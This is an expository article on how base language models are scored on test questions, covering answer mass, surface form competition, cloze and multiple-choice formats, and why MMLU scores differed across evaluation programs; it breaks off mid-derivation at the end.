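# Measuring task behaviour in base models that are not performing the task

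## What does a base model do when it is given a test question?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text, before any training to follow instructions. Researchers often give base models test questions and use the resulting probabilities to score the models, rank them and make claims about their internal mechanisms. However, a test question can be followed by many kinds of text that do not answer it. If the model assigns most of the probability to a line break or another question, little is left for the right answer, and the meaning of that small probability depends on how the researcher treats the other continuations.

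### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. These are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which in many current models has a hundred thousand entries or more. Given some text, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, define these numbers, the logits, as the raw predictions before any normalisation. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

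$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities must sum to one, a token's probability can fall while its own logit stays the same, for example when the logit of a line break rises. But the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits.

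Many answers are longer than one token. The probability of a string is then the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_k \log P(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the answer. Suppose a model gives "New" a probability of 0.02 after a question about India, and "Delhi" a probability of 0.9 once "New" is in place. The string "New Delhi" then has a probability of 0.018. The model does not have to write anything for this. As Biderman and colleagues explain, the evaluator joins prompt and answer, drops the last answer token, runs the model once and reads the probability of each answer token off the output at the position before it.

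An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. None of these exceeds one, so extra tokens can only lower the product, and long answers are at a disadvantage. Evaluators often correct for this. For example, *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than 100 languages, divides each answer's log-probability by its length in bytes.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

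A base model learns mostly from text other than questions and answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models, describes the 5.93 trillion tokens of the models' main training stage as 76% web pages, about 14% academic documents, 7% program code, and small shares of mathematics and encyclopedia text. A model that predicts this text well has learned how web pages, papers and code files tend to continue.

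Instruction tuning continues the training on pairs of instructions and responses. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective as minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction})$, which is still next-token prediction on different text. In the paper's example, an instruction-tuned model that is asked for a tiramisu recipe should respond to the request, while a base model may continue the pattern with a request for a cake recipe. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and a reward signal makes the better ones more probable.

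The distinction between the two kinds of model has become less clear. The Olmo 3 developers kept question-answer pairs and chat data out of the main stage, but they added both in a later stage of *base* training, including a set of instruction data with the messages joined by blank lines. They used blank lines because, when they tried the same data with the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, the model produced those tokens during tests and its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) adds that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama or Mistral were trained on the output of other language models.

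In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition mathematics questions with no surrounding text. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base tried least often, and Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure base model". They guess that Qwen's developers trained on questions and answers joined into single texts. So "base" is a matter of degree, and a finding about one base model may not hold for another.

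### What can follow the word "Answer:"

A base model given a question or instruction may continue the text instead of responding to it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, prints outputs from the base model GPT-3 beside InstructGPT's. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. Asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote another question about socks, an answer to it, and another question. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate this behaviour but did not select the outputs, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time.

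The model is working correctly when it produces these outputs, because the web contains lists of writing assignments and exams in which options follow the question. A plain factual question can also be continued in several sensible ways. The continuations below are invented examples for the prompt "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer:".

| Continuation | Where such text is normal |
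|---|---|
| Canberra | a quiz with the answers beside the questions |
| a line break, then "Canberra" | study notes that put each answer on its own line |
| a line break, then "Question: What is the capital of New Zealand?" | a worksheet with the answers left blank |
| "I always thought it was Sydney, but my teacher marked it wrong" | a reply in a forum |
| "See page 94" | a textbook |

The prompt alone does not settle which kind of page this is, and a good predictor spreads its probability accordingly.

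There is direct experimental evidence that training text determines how a base model responds to a test question. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied how the base model Olmo-3-7B begins its responses to mathematics problems. Responses that open with a new line and "Answer" tend to be short answers, while those that open with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" tend to become long deliberations. "Okay" also opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the model's later training data. To test whether this link was causal, Wang and colleagues edited the data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. In one version, they replaced the label "Question:" in short question-answer documents with "Okay,". The "Okay" opening then led the model to write a new question instead of solving the one in the prompt, and accuracy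 with that opening was 0.2%, compared with 38.3% in a run without the relabelling.

### The answer set and the two formulations

To score a test item, the evaluator must choose an answer set, which is the set of strings that count as possible answers. For a question about the capital of Australia, the set might contain the right answer "Canberra" and the wrong answer "Sydney". Any other output falls outside the set, including sensible ones such as "The capital is Canberra".

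The cloze formulation leaves the options out of the prompt and scores each full answer text as a continuation:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Answer:
```

The answer set here is "Canberra" and "Sydney". The multiple-choice formulation lists the options and scores their letters:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
 A. Sydney
 B. Canberra
Answer:
```

In the multiple-choice form, the answer set is "A" and "B", and the model has to connect a city with a letter. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, points out that this is an unnatural task for a pure text predictor, which is why the developers of GPT-3 turned to the cloze form. But the cloze form cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above", because the model never sees the other options. Both forms remain in use, and *Models Know Models Best*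 (2026) compares them across 22 models.

Small formatting details change which tokens the answer set contains. Most tokenisers, which split text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each option's letter, so that the "B" in the list and the "B" after "Answer:" are the same token.

Either prompt can also begin with solved examples, often called "shots". With one such example, the cloze prompt becomes:

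```
Question: What is the capital of Canada?
Answer: Ottawa

Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Answer:
```

and the multiple-choice prompt becomes:

```
Question: What is the capital of Canada?
 A. Toronto
 B. Ottawa
Answer: B

Question: What is the capital of Australia?
 A. Sydney
 B. Canberra
Answer:
```

The solved item shows that a city, or a letter, comes straight after "Answer:" in this kind of document, but it gives no information about Australia. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes solved examples as a way to resolve the ambiguity of a short prompt. Gu and colleagues use five per task, chosen by hand to balance the correct letters. An unbalanced set, such as four As and one B, could suggest a pattern unrelated to the questions.

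Base models sometimes fail to give a valid answer even when the prompt explicitly cues one. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) tested language models on survey questions with numbered options and ended the prompt for base models with "My response number is". The base models still gave a much larger share of invalid responses than the instruction-tuned ones.

### Knowing, preferring and performing

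Suppose a base model is given the cloze prompt without solved examples and assigns the following probabilities to the next token. The numbers are illustrative, and for simplicity each city is a single token.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.03 |
| Sydney | 0.01 |
| line break | 0.48 |
| all other tokens together | 0.48 |

The answer mass, the total probability of the answer set, is 0.04. In a hundred continuations sampled from these probabilities, about three would begin with "Canberra", one with "Sydney" and 48 with a line break. Some of those line breaks might be followed by "Canberra", so the 0.03 probability that the right answer comes *immediately* is lower than the probability that it comes at all.

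A researcher could use these numbers to support three quite different claims.

One claim is that the model gives the right answer a higher probability than a rival answer. On this prompt, Canberra is three times as probable as Sydney, which directly supports the claim. But the claim covers only this pair of strings after this prompt, and a different wording could reverse the result.

The model does not seem to be performing the task, which would mean treating the text as a question to answer and putting most of its probability on answers. About 96% of continuations begin with something other than an answer.

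It is harder to define what it means for the model to know the answer, but a workable definition is that some prompt or procedure can draw the information out of it. The preference for Canberra is weak evidence of knowledge, since a model with no idea about Australia would still rank one city above the other and would be right about half the time over many such items. Failure to perform the task is hardly evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Performing the task does not imply knowledge either, since a model could put 0.95 probability on the answer set, with nearly all of it on Sydney.

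Hewitt and colleagues found experimentally that a model can prefer the right response to a wrong one without producing a good response itself. They took instructions paired with good responses and checked how often a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to another, randomly chosen instruction. The base model Llama-2-7B did so for 80.4% of pairs and its instruction-tuned version for 77.4%. Yet when the two models wrote responses freely, a model acting as judge preferred the base model's output only 2.4% of the time. Their proposed explanation resembles the Canberra example, in that the right response can be more probable than the wrong one while some string that isn't a response at all is more probable than both. The ranking test is easy, though, because a response about tiramisu shares its topic and vocabulary with a request for tiramisu, and recognising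 that overlap requires less than knowing a fact.

Wang and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark when it began its responses freely, and 78% when they started each response with "Okay". The model's weights were the same in both cases, and the supplied opening gave no hint about any solution. They conclude that researchers should distinguish what a model can do from what it is likely to do. However, they found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

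*Global PIQA* scores base models by comparing the log-probabilities of the candidate answers, which tests preference among them without requiring the model to produce an answer. It scores instruction-tuned models on the text they generate, which requires them to perform the task. The accuracies of a base model and an instruction-tuned model on the same benchmark can therefore measure different things.

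### Why researchers measure base models at all

Developers need to test models before they have learned to answer questions. Base training took over 90% of the computation used to develop Olmo 3, and decisions about the training data have to be made before or during that stage. Qian and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which a developer trains small models on several candidate datasets and picks the dataset whose model scores best. Ordinary accuracy is often useless for this comparison because small models do no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. The Olmo 3 developers instead tracked how much probability their small models gave to the correct answer text, adjusted for its length. A misleading measurement at this stage can lead a developer to use the wrong data for the full training run. Finished base models also need testing, since other developers have to choose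 which one to tune.

Researchers who study model internals instead want to see how a network stores a fact or carries out a computation. A base model lets them study what next-token prediction produced before later training altered it. They also need an output to measure, often the probability or logit of an answer token.

Finally, nobody can tell what tuning added without measuring the model beforehand. Liu and colleagues found passages of self-correction in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, a behaviour that others had credited to later reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues compared Olmo-3-7B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, position by position on the same text. The two models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens of the response and only slightly after that, so in this case much of what looked like a new ability to reason was a higher probability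 of starting the response in the right way.

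## How much probability falls outside the answers, and why?

In the Canberra example, the two cities in the answer set had a combined probability of 0.04, and the other 0.96 went to everything else the model might write. Evaluators often drop this remainder without examining it. But it can include the right answer in other words, the start of a sentence that later gives the answer, or a new exam question. These have different implications for a test score.

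### Answer mass

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, define the answer mass of a prompt $x$ with answer set $L$ as

$$M = \sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell \mid x)$$

The answer mass is one if the model always continues with one of the listed answers, and close to zero if it almost never does. Only text immediately after the prompt counts.

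The sum is a probability only if no answer is the beginning of another. Suppose the options are "2" and "200", and the model writes "200" with probability 0.6 and "2" alone with probability 0.3. If "200" starts with the token "2", the string "2" has probability 0.9, because both continuations start with it, and the sum is 1.5. Wiegreffe and colleagues prove that the sum cannot exceed one when there is no such overlap. One version of their proof extends every answer to the same length in all possible ways. Without overlap, the extended strings are all different, and the probabilities of all strings of that length add up to one. Overlaps were rare in their data, affecting at most 24 of 1,140 questions in one benchmark and none of 500 in another. They matter more when the answers are numbers. The scoring rule in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026)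 therefore multiplies a number's probability by the probability that the next token is not a digit, so that "1" gets no credit when the model is writing "12".

Many evaluators look only at the next token. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, add up the probabilities of the options' distinct first tokens. This gives an upper limit on the answer mass, since "New" can begin "New York" as well as "New Delhi". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) used an interface that returns only the five most probable tokens, so the sum excluded any valid answer ranked below fifth. The researchers omitted results with a sum under 0.90 from every analysis that needed the full distribution.

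### What makes up the remainder

Some of this probability goes to synonyms of the listed answers. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 can answer "USA", "United States" or "United States of America", but a multiple-choice test lists only one of these. If the options are "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. Replacing "USA" with "U.S. of A." makes "Canada" the more probable option.

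Other continuations differ from a listed answer only in spelling or tokenisation. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space before it are separate tokens, and *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) adds up the probabilities of all the variants. Summing can change which answer is chosen. In an example from the depression study, an option with two variants at 0.25 each beats an option with a single variant at 0.40, although the single variant is the model's most probable next token.

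The space before an answer letter changes the letter's token and has a large effect on accuracy. An evaluator can end the prompt at the colon of "Answer:" and read the spaced letter, or add a space to the prompt and read the bare letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares these two formats across 15 models. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, the base model Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.47% with the bare letter and 63.93% with the spaced one. Also adding a space before each letter in the option list, as Gu and colleagues do, did not help the model, which then scored 63.25%. For Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the spaced letter raised accuracy by more than 11%. A likely reason is that tokenisers normally attach the space to the letter, so a prompt that ends in a lone space is unlike most training text. However, *Mind the Gap* rescales the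 letters' probabilities to sum to one, so its results do not show how much either format raises or lowers the answer mass.

A careless correction for spaces can produce a high but meaningless answer mass. Guo and colleagues tested this on G-Eval, which uses a language model to rate texts and whose prompt ends without a space. Adding a space before each of the five possible ratings raised their combined first-token probability on Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.99. But all five ratings then began with the same space token, so their first-token probabilities could not distinguish them.

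A model can also begin with a preamble. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "I believe the answer is A", which names an option but starts with a token outside the answer set. The paper also gives the reverse case, "A possible answer could be C", which starts with the token "A", so an evaluator who reads only the first token counts option C's probability toward option A.

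The remaining probability goes to text that gives none of the listed answers. This includes answers the test writer did not offer, such as "Melbourne", and generic replies such as "I don't know", which often receive high probability according to Holtzman and colleagues. It also includes text that is not an answer, such as the next question on a worksheet.

### Estimating each share

The logits show how much probability falls outside the answers, but not what kinds of text it goes to, because one token can begin several kinds. After a line break, the model might write "Canberra" or a question about New Zealand. A researcher can estimate the probability of each kind by sampling many continuations at the model's own probabilities, letting each run long enough to show whether it gives an answer, and calculating the fraction that belong to each kind. For a kind with true probability $p$, the standard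 error with $N$ samples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. If $p$ is 0.04, this is about 0.02 with 100 samples and 0.004 with 2,000.

Wang and colleagues sorted 2,000 responses from the base model Olmo-3-7B by their openings, with four responses for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The prompt lacked a final full stop, so most responses began with one.

| Opening | Share of responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
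| full stop and a single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| full stop and a blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

After a single line break, the most common next words were "Answer" (29%) and "Problem" (24%). Responses that continued with "Answer" were right 14% of the time, and those that continued with "Problem" 1% of the time. After a blank line, 95% of responses continued with "Okay".

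At most 15% of these responses could have begun directly with an answer, yet 41.5% of them ended with the right one. So a low answer mass at the first position does not prove that the model is not doing the task. Another base model, Llama-3.1-8B, did much worse, with no extractable answer in 94% of its responses. These can include both text that never answers and answers in a form that the extraction rule misses.

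Sorting continuations by hand is slow, so the reliability of automatic sorting matters. Guo and colleagues studied it in instruction-tuned models. Their prompts quote an exam question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then ask the model to forecast how many of a hundred readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. They generated one continuation per prompt by taking the most probable token at each step, and classified it with fixed rules. On four of the models, 62 or 63 of the 64 continuations began by answering the quoted question. Three people labelled a sample of 100 continuations from eight models, and their labels agreed with the rules on 92.

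One continuation per prompt can show the most likely behaviour, but not how probability is divided among behaviours. Sampling cannot detect very rare answers. On a related set of 120 prompts, the median probability of the forecast options' first tokens on Qwen3-4B was about $10^{-15}$, which can be measured only from the logits. Low answer mass therefore also occurs outside base models. These models followed the instruction inside the quoted question.

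Two other models in the study, Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, failed because their chat formats omitted the space that should come before the answer. In about half the cases, the most probable next token was that space. Labelling these cases "not an answer" would hide the cause, so it helps to check the end of the prompt before interpreting the categories.

### Surface form competition

Holtzman and colleagues argued that models look worse than they are because synonyms and spelling variants of an answer must share a limited amount of probability, and the test counts only one wording. They called this surface form competition. In their main example, a person wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but a model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not listed. "Puddle"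 has fewer common synonyms, so it loses less probability to unlisted wordings.

Holtzman and colleagues tested the idea with COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One item asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. Under the usual scoring, GPT-3 gave the crowded answer the higher score. The researchers then reversed the item, measuring the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Because the scored string was the same in both cases, different wordings could not compete for probability, and 3 AM now scored higher. The reversed form was also less sensitive to trivial changes. Replacing "3 AM" with "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original form, a factor of roughly 55 in probability, but both versions scored about −12 in the reversed form.

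These examples show that wording affects the scores, but the full dataset gives less support to the claim that wording explains the errors. If competition were depressing accuracy, plain probability scoring should have done better on the reversed items. Its accuracy rose for four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest GPT-3 model, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues still concluded that competition was the primary cause of weak scores, mainly because only on the original items did plain scoring do worse than their corrected score, which is based on pointwise mutual information. They also noted that "so" and "because" are not perfect inverses, so the reversed items may differ in difficulty.

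### When other wordings can change the chosen answer

Nobody had measured surface form competition directly, so Wiegreffe and colleagues set out to define it. For each answer $\ell$, let $G_\ell$ be the set of all strings that express the same answer, including $\ell$ itself. The amount of competition is then

$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in L} \left( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \right)$$

This is the total probability of all the unlisted wordings. Computing it exactly would require a complete list of the ways to express every answer, which is rarely available. But it is at most $1 - M$ if no string expresses two different answers, because the probabilities of the sets $G_\ell$ then add up to at most one, and the listed wordings account for $M$ of that.

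This limit can settle whether other wordings could have changed the model's choice. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the top answer and $p_2$ that of the runner-up. The worst case for the top answer is that all the probability outside the answer set belongs to synonyms of the runner-up. The runner-up would then have $p_2 + (1 - M)$ and would still lose if

$$1 - M < p_1 - p_2$$

Every other option starts with no more than $p_2$, so none of them could win either.

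Wiegreffe and colleagues illustrate this with a two-option version of the bath question. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The answer mass is 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable.

In the Canberra example, 0.96 of the probability lies outside the answer set and the gap between the cities is 0.02, so the bound leaves either order possible. If one in twenty of the line breaks led to "Sydney" and none led to "Canberra", that would add 0.024 to Sydney and reverse the order. The order may still be right, because most of the 0.96 could be worksheet questions that favour neither city. A researcher could check by sampling continuations and counting how often each city appears as the answer in any wording.

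The condition is strict. It always fails when the answer mass is one half or less, because the gap between two answers cannot exceed the answer mass. With only two options, it holds exactly when the top answer has more than half of all the probability. The condition covers only the effect of wording, so a choice that meets it can still be wrong.

### Answer mass and accuracy in the 2023 experiments

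Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested whether raising the answer mass improves accuracy. They used three base models (GPT-3 curie, GPT-3 davinci and OPT 30B) and three that had received further training (davinci-instruct-beta, FLAN-T5 XXL and text-davinci-003). All six are several generations old, and newer base models have often been trained on more question-and-answer text. The questions came from MMLU, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and OpenbookQA (elementary science). They posed each question in three formats: alone, with the options listed in a sentence, and with lettered options. The model scored the answer texts in the first two formats and the letters in the third. Each prompt included zero, one, two, four or eight solved examples.

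To separate the effects of the question and the options, they also ran prompts that had no solved examples and contained only the question or only the options. On MMLU, listing the options without the question raised the average answer mass from 0% to about 67%. Adding the question then raised the mass by only about 3 percentage points but accuracy by about 12. The list of options gives the model the strings that count as answers, but the model needs the question to choose among them. Answer mass therefore mainly measures how well the model has picked up the format.

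The table gives their MMLU results with one solved example. Random guessing would score 25%. The last column is the rank correlation between answer mass and accuracy across all formats and numbers of examples.

| Model | Question alone: mass | Question alone: accuracy | Lettered options: mass | Lettered options: accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| curie (base) | 2.6% | 34.2% | 98.5% | 26.4% | −0.84 |
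| OPT 30B (base) | 2.5% | 33.9% | 97.9% | 27.3% | −0.84 |
| davinci (base) | 4.4% | 38.5% | 98.7% | 41.2% | 0.45 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 3.4% | 38.1% | 97.6% | 40.1% | 0.47 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3.4% | 34.2% | 99.4% | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% | 65.3% | 0.98 |

With lettered options, curie gave almost all its probability to the letters but chose among them little better than chance. The contrast was starker for OPT 30B on CommonsenseQA with eight solved examples. When the question appeared without options, its answer mass was 8.7% and it scored 64.0%. With lettered options, its answer mass rose to 98.9% but its score fell to 20.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

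The negative correlations between answer mass and accuracy for curie and OPT 30B mostly reflect the models' difficulty in matching letters to answers, so they do not show that higher answer mass made the models less accurate. Each correlation is based on fifteen combinations of format and number of examples, and the format changes both quantities at once. The low-mass results come from the question-only prompts, and the high-mass results come mostly from prompts with lettered options. Further training does not explain the whole pattern, since davinci-instruct-beta behaved almost identically to davinci, which is the same size.

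With lettered options and one solved example, the bound on surface form competition ruled out any effect of other wordings for 79% of MMLU questions on curie and 88% on davinci. With the question alone, it did so for only 1% and 3%. Yet curie and OPT 30B were most accurate with the question alone, the format in which other wordings might have altered nearly every choice. Even a fairly high average probability on the answers may not be enough to rule out an effect. With lettered options but no solved example, davinci put 67.5% of its probability on the letters, but the bound ruled out an effect for only 1.1% of questions.

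### Newer measurements

Papers on recent base models seldom report answer mass, so the best evidence is indirect. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares the Pythia base models with people who were asked to complete sentences, where a word's human probability is the share of people who supplied it. Pythia-2.8B matched the human preferences best but still showed "major deficiencies in assigning probability mass to human completions", and the other sizes behaved similarly. These were ordinary sentences, so an unfamiliar test format cannot be the only reason that probability falls outside the expected answers. Some shortfall is inevitable in this comparison, because the human probabilities add up to one over the words that participants gave, while a model must leave some probability for reasonable words that nobody in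 the sample chose.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) separately tracks the probabilities of right and wrong answers as models receive more training computation. On several benchmarks, the two tended to rise together, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude. The right answer can therefore become more probable because the model puts more probability on the answers in general, without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

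## What does low answer mass do to accuracy and answer probability?

Low answer mass can leave a model's accuracy unchanged or reduce it to zero, depending on how the evaluator calculates accuracy. It always limits answer probability, because the right answer cannot be more probable than the whole answer set. Papers often report a score without explaining exactly how it was calculated, so two scores for the same model on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

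### Three kinds of accuracy

*Answer-set accuracy* compares only the listed answers. The evaluator computes the probability of each one and treats the most probable as the model's choice. In the Canberra example, the right answer has a probability of 0.03 and Sydney 0.01, so the model is scored as correct. The 0.96 that goes to other text doesn't affect the score.

*Top-token accuracy* compares the right answer with the whole vocabulary. The model is right only if greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, would produce the answer. In the example, the most probable token is a line break, with a probability of 0.48, so the model is wrong. Biderman and colleagues describe a version for longer answers that needs no text generation, because the single run that gives an answer's probability also shows whether each of its tokens is the most probable one at its position.

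If the answers are single tokens and the prompt stays the same, top-token accuracy cannot exceed answer-set accuracy, because a correct answer that is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is also the most probable option. The two accuracies differ only on questions where the correct answer is the most probable option but a token outside the answer set is more probable. Such questions are rare when the answer mass is close to one. With longer answers, top-token accuracy can exceed answer-set accuracy, because the most probable first token does not always begin the most probable string.

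To measure *generated-answer accuracy*, a program searches the model's output for an answer and compares it with the correct one. In the Canberra example, the result depends on what the model writes after the line break and how the program searches. If the next line is "Canberra", a program that skips blank lines finds the right answer, but one that stops at the first line break finds nothing. If the model goes on to write a question about New Zealand and answers it, a program that takes the last city in the text records "Wellington".

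*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) describes a real model output that four search rules handled differently. One rule took an answer from the model's preliminary reasoning and missed its final statement. Another searched for a LaTeX box and found the text of an option instead of its letter. A third took the last letter it found, a "C" that was a unit of measurement in the option. Only the most flexible rule found the model's final answer.

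The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an MMLU scorer that combines methods. It takes the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and strips any spaces or line breaks. If the result is not a valid choice, it uses the most probable of A, B, C and D instead. The score is almost the same as answer-set accuracy because, unlike with top-token accuracy, an answer is never marked wrong just because the top token is outside the set. The stripping can change the score only when the top token is a variant such as a letter with a space before it.

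### Three scores for MMLU in 2023

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard for open language models noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, investigated and reported in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* that three widely used programs calculated the MMLU score in three different ways.

The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, had the model generate text and marked it right only if it was the correct letter. The Harness, which the non-profit group EleutherAI maintains and the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of whole strings made of a letter and the answer text, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". Hugging Face described a hypothetical model that ranks the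 right letter above the other three but ranks the word "Zygote" above all four. The original program would mark this model right, but HELM would mark it wrong.

Hugging Face ran eight base models through all three programs. The table gives six of them, with scores in per cent.

| Model | Original (letters only) | HELM (generated letter) | Harness (letter and text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
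| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The choice of program changed the ranking. LLaMA-65B scored about seven points higher than Falcon-40B on the original program and HELM, but four points lower on the Harness.

However, the "Zygote" problem hardly affected these scores. The original program's scores and HELM's differed by at most 2.4 points on all eight models. All three programs put five solved examples in the prompt, and Wiegreffe and colleagues found that similar base models put about 98% of their probability on the letters after even one such example, so the top token is nearly always a letter. For five of the eight models, HELM's score was slightly higher. Ignoring tokens outside the set cannot lower a score, so some other difference must explain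 this. The prompts differed in small ways, such as whether "Question:" preceded the question, and the solved examples may have come in a different order.

The large differences came from scoring the answer text along with the letter. Models that scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when only the letters were scored gained seven points or more on the Harness, while the two largest LLaMA models lost 13 to 15. Hugging Face does not explain the pattern. The weaker models may have been unable to match letters to answers, as with GPT-3 curie in the experiments by Wiegreffe and colleagues, but gained some information from the wording. When a model can choose the right letter, scoring the text as well can lead it to a wrong answer because the options differ in length and wording.

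EleutherAI then changed its program to match the original. Other details can still change an MMLU score. Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over all questions instead of over the 57 subjects changes the result by several points, and that researchers often do not report which average they used.

### Similar scores from different answers

Two methods can give similar accuracies while choosing different answers to many of the questions. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, compared two methods on ten models, with no solved examples in the prompts. They ended each prompt with "The correct answer is" and took the most probable letter as the model's answer, then let the model write a response freely and checked whether it gave the same answer.

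For the base model LLaMA-1-7B on MMLU, the two methods, by letter and by generation, gave the same answer on 25.2% of questions, about as often as two unrelated guesses among four options would. For LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy was nearly equal, at 31.8% by letter and 32.6% by generation, but the answers agreed on only 69.3% of questions. For the larger LLaMA-2-70B, they agreed on 76.4%. At each size of LLaMA-2, the two methods agreed more often for the chat version than for the base version, but instruction tuning lowered agreement for Mistral-7B from 43.5% to 39.2%.

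Lyu and colleagues did not measure answer mass, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement it explains. Low answer mass may have contributed, because "The correct answer is" can be followed by "option B", a bracket or the answer text, all of which begin with tokens other than the letter. When the researchers added "option" to the end of the prompt and scored the options as sequences, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 38.5% to 59.7%, but the change in scoring may account for some of the gain.

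An instruction-tuned model's accuracy can also differ sharply between scoring methods. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that Gemma-7B-Instruct scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first-token probabilities and 50.8% by the answers in its text, while Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 53.2% and 53.6%. So the size of the gap depends on how a model tends to begin its responses.

Accuracy can also differ between generation and probability scoring for reasons other than low answer mass. In *HEAD-QA v2*, Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on questions from Spanish healthcare exams. On the English version, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.15% when it generated an answer and 54.15% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts. The prompt listed all the options only for generation. The probability comparison scored each option separately, and the researchers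 think this kept the model from eliminating bad options. Only 0.43% of the generated responses contained no valid answer, so the model had little trouble with the output format.

### From log-probability to accuracy

Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average log-probability on ordinary text will improve with more training computation, but benchmark accuracy is much harder to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They followed the steps that turn the log-probability of a correct answer $c$ into accuracy:

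$$\log P(c \mid x) \;\rightarrow\; P(c \mid x) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell \mid x)} \;\rightarrow\; 1 \text{ or } 0$$

The fraction is the conditional answer probability, the correct answer's share of the answer mass. The last step gives 1 if the correct answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise. In the Canberra example, the four values are −3.5, 0.03, 0.75 and 1.

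The denominator of the fraction is the answer mass $M$, so

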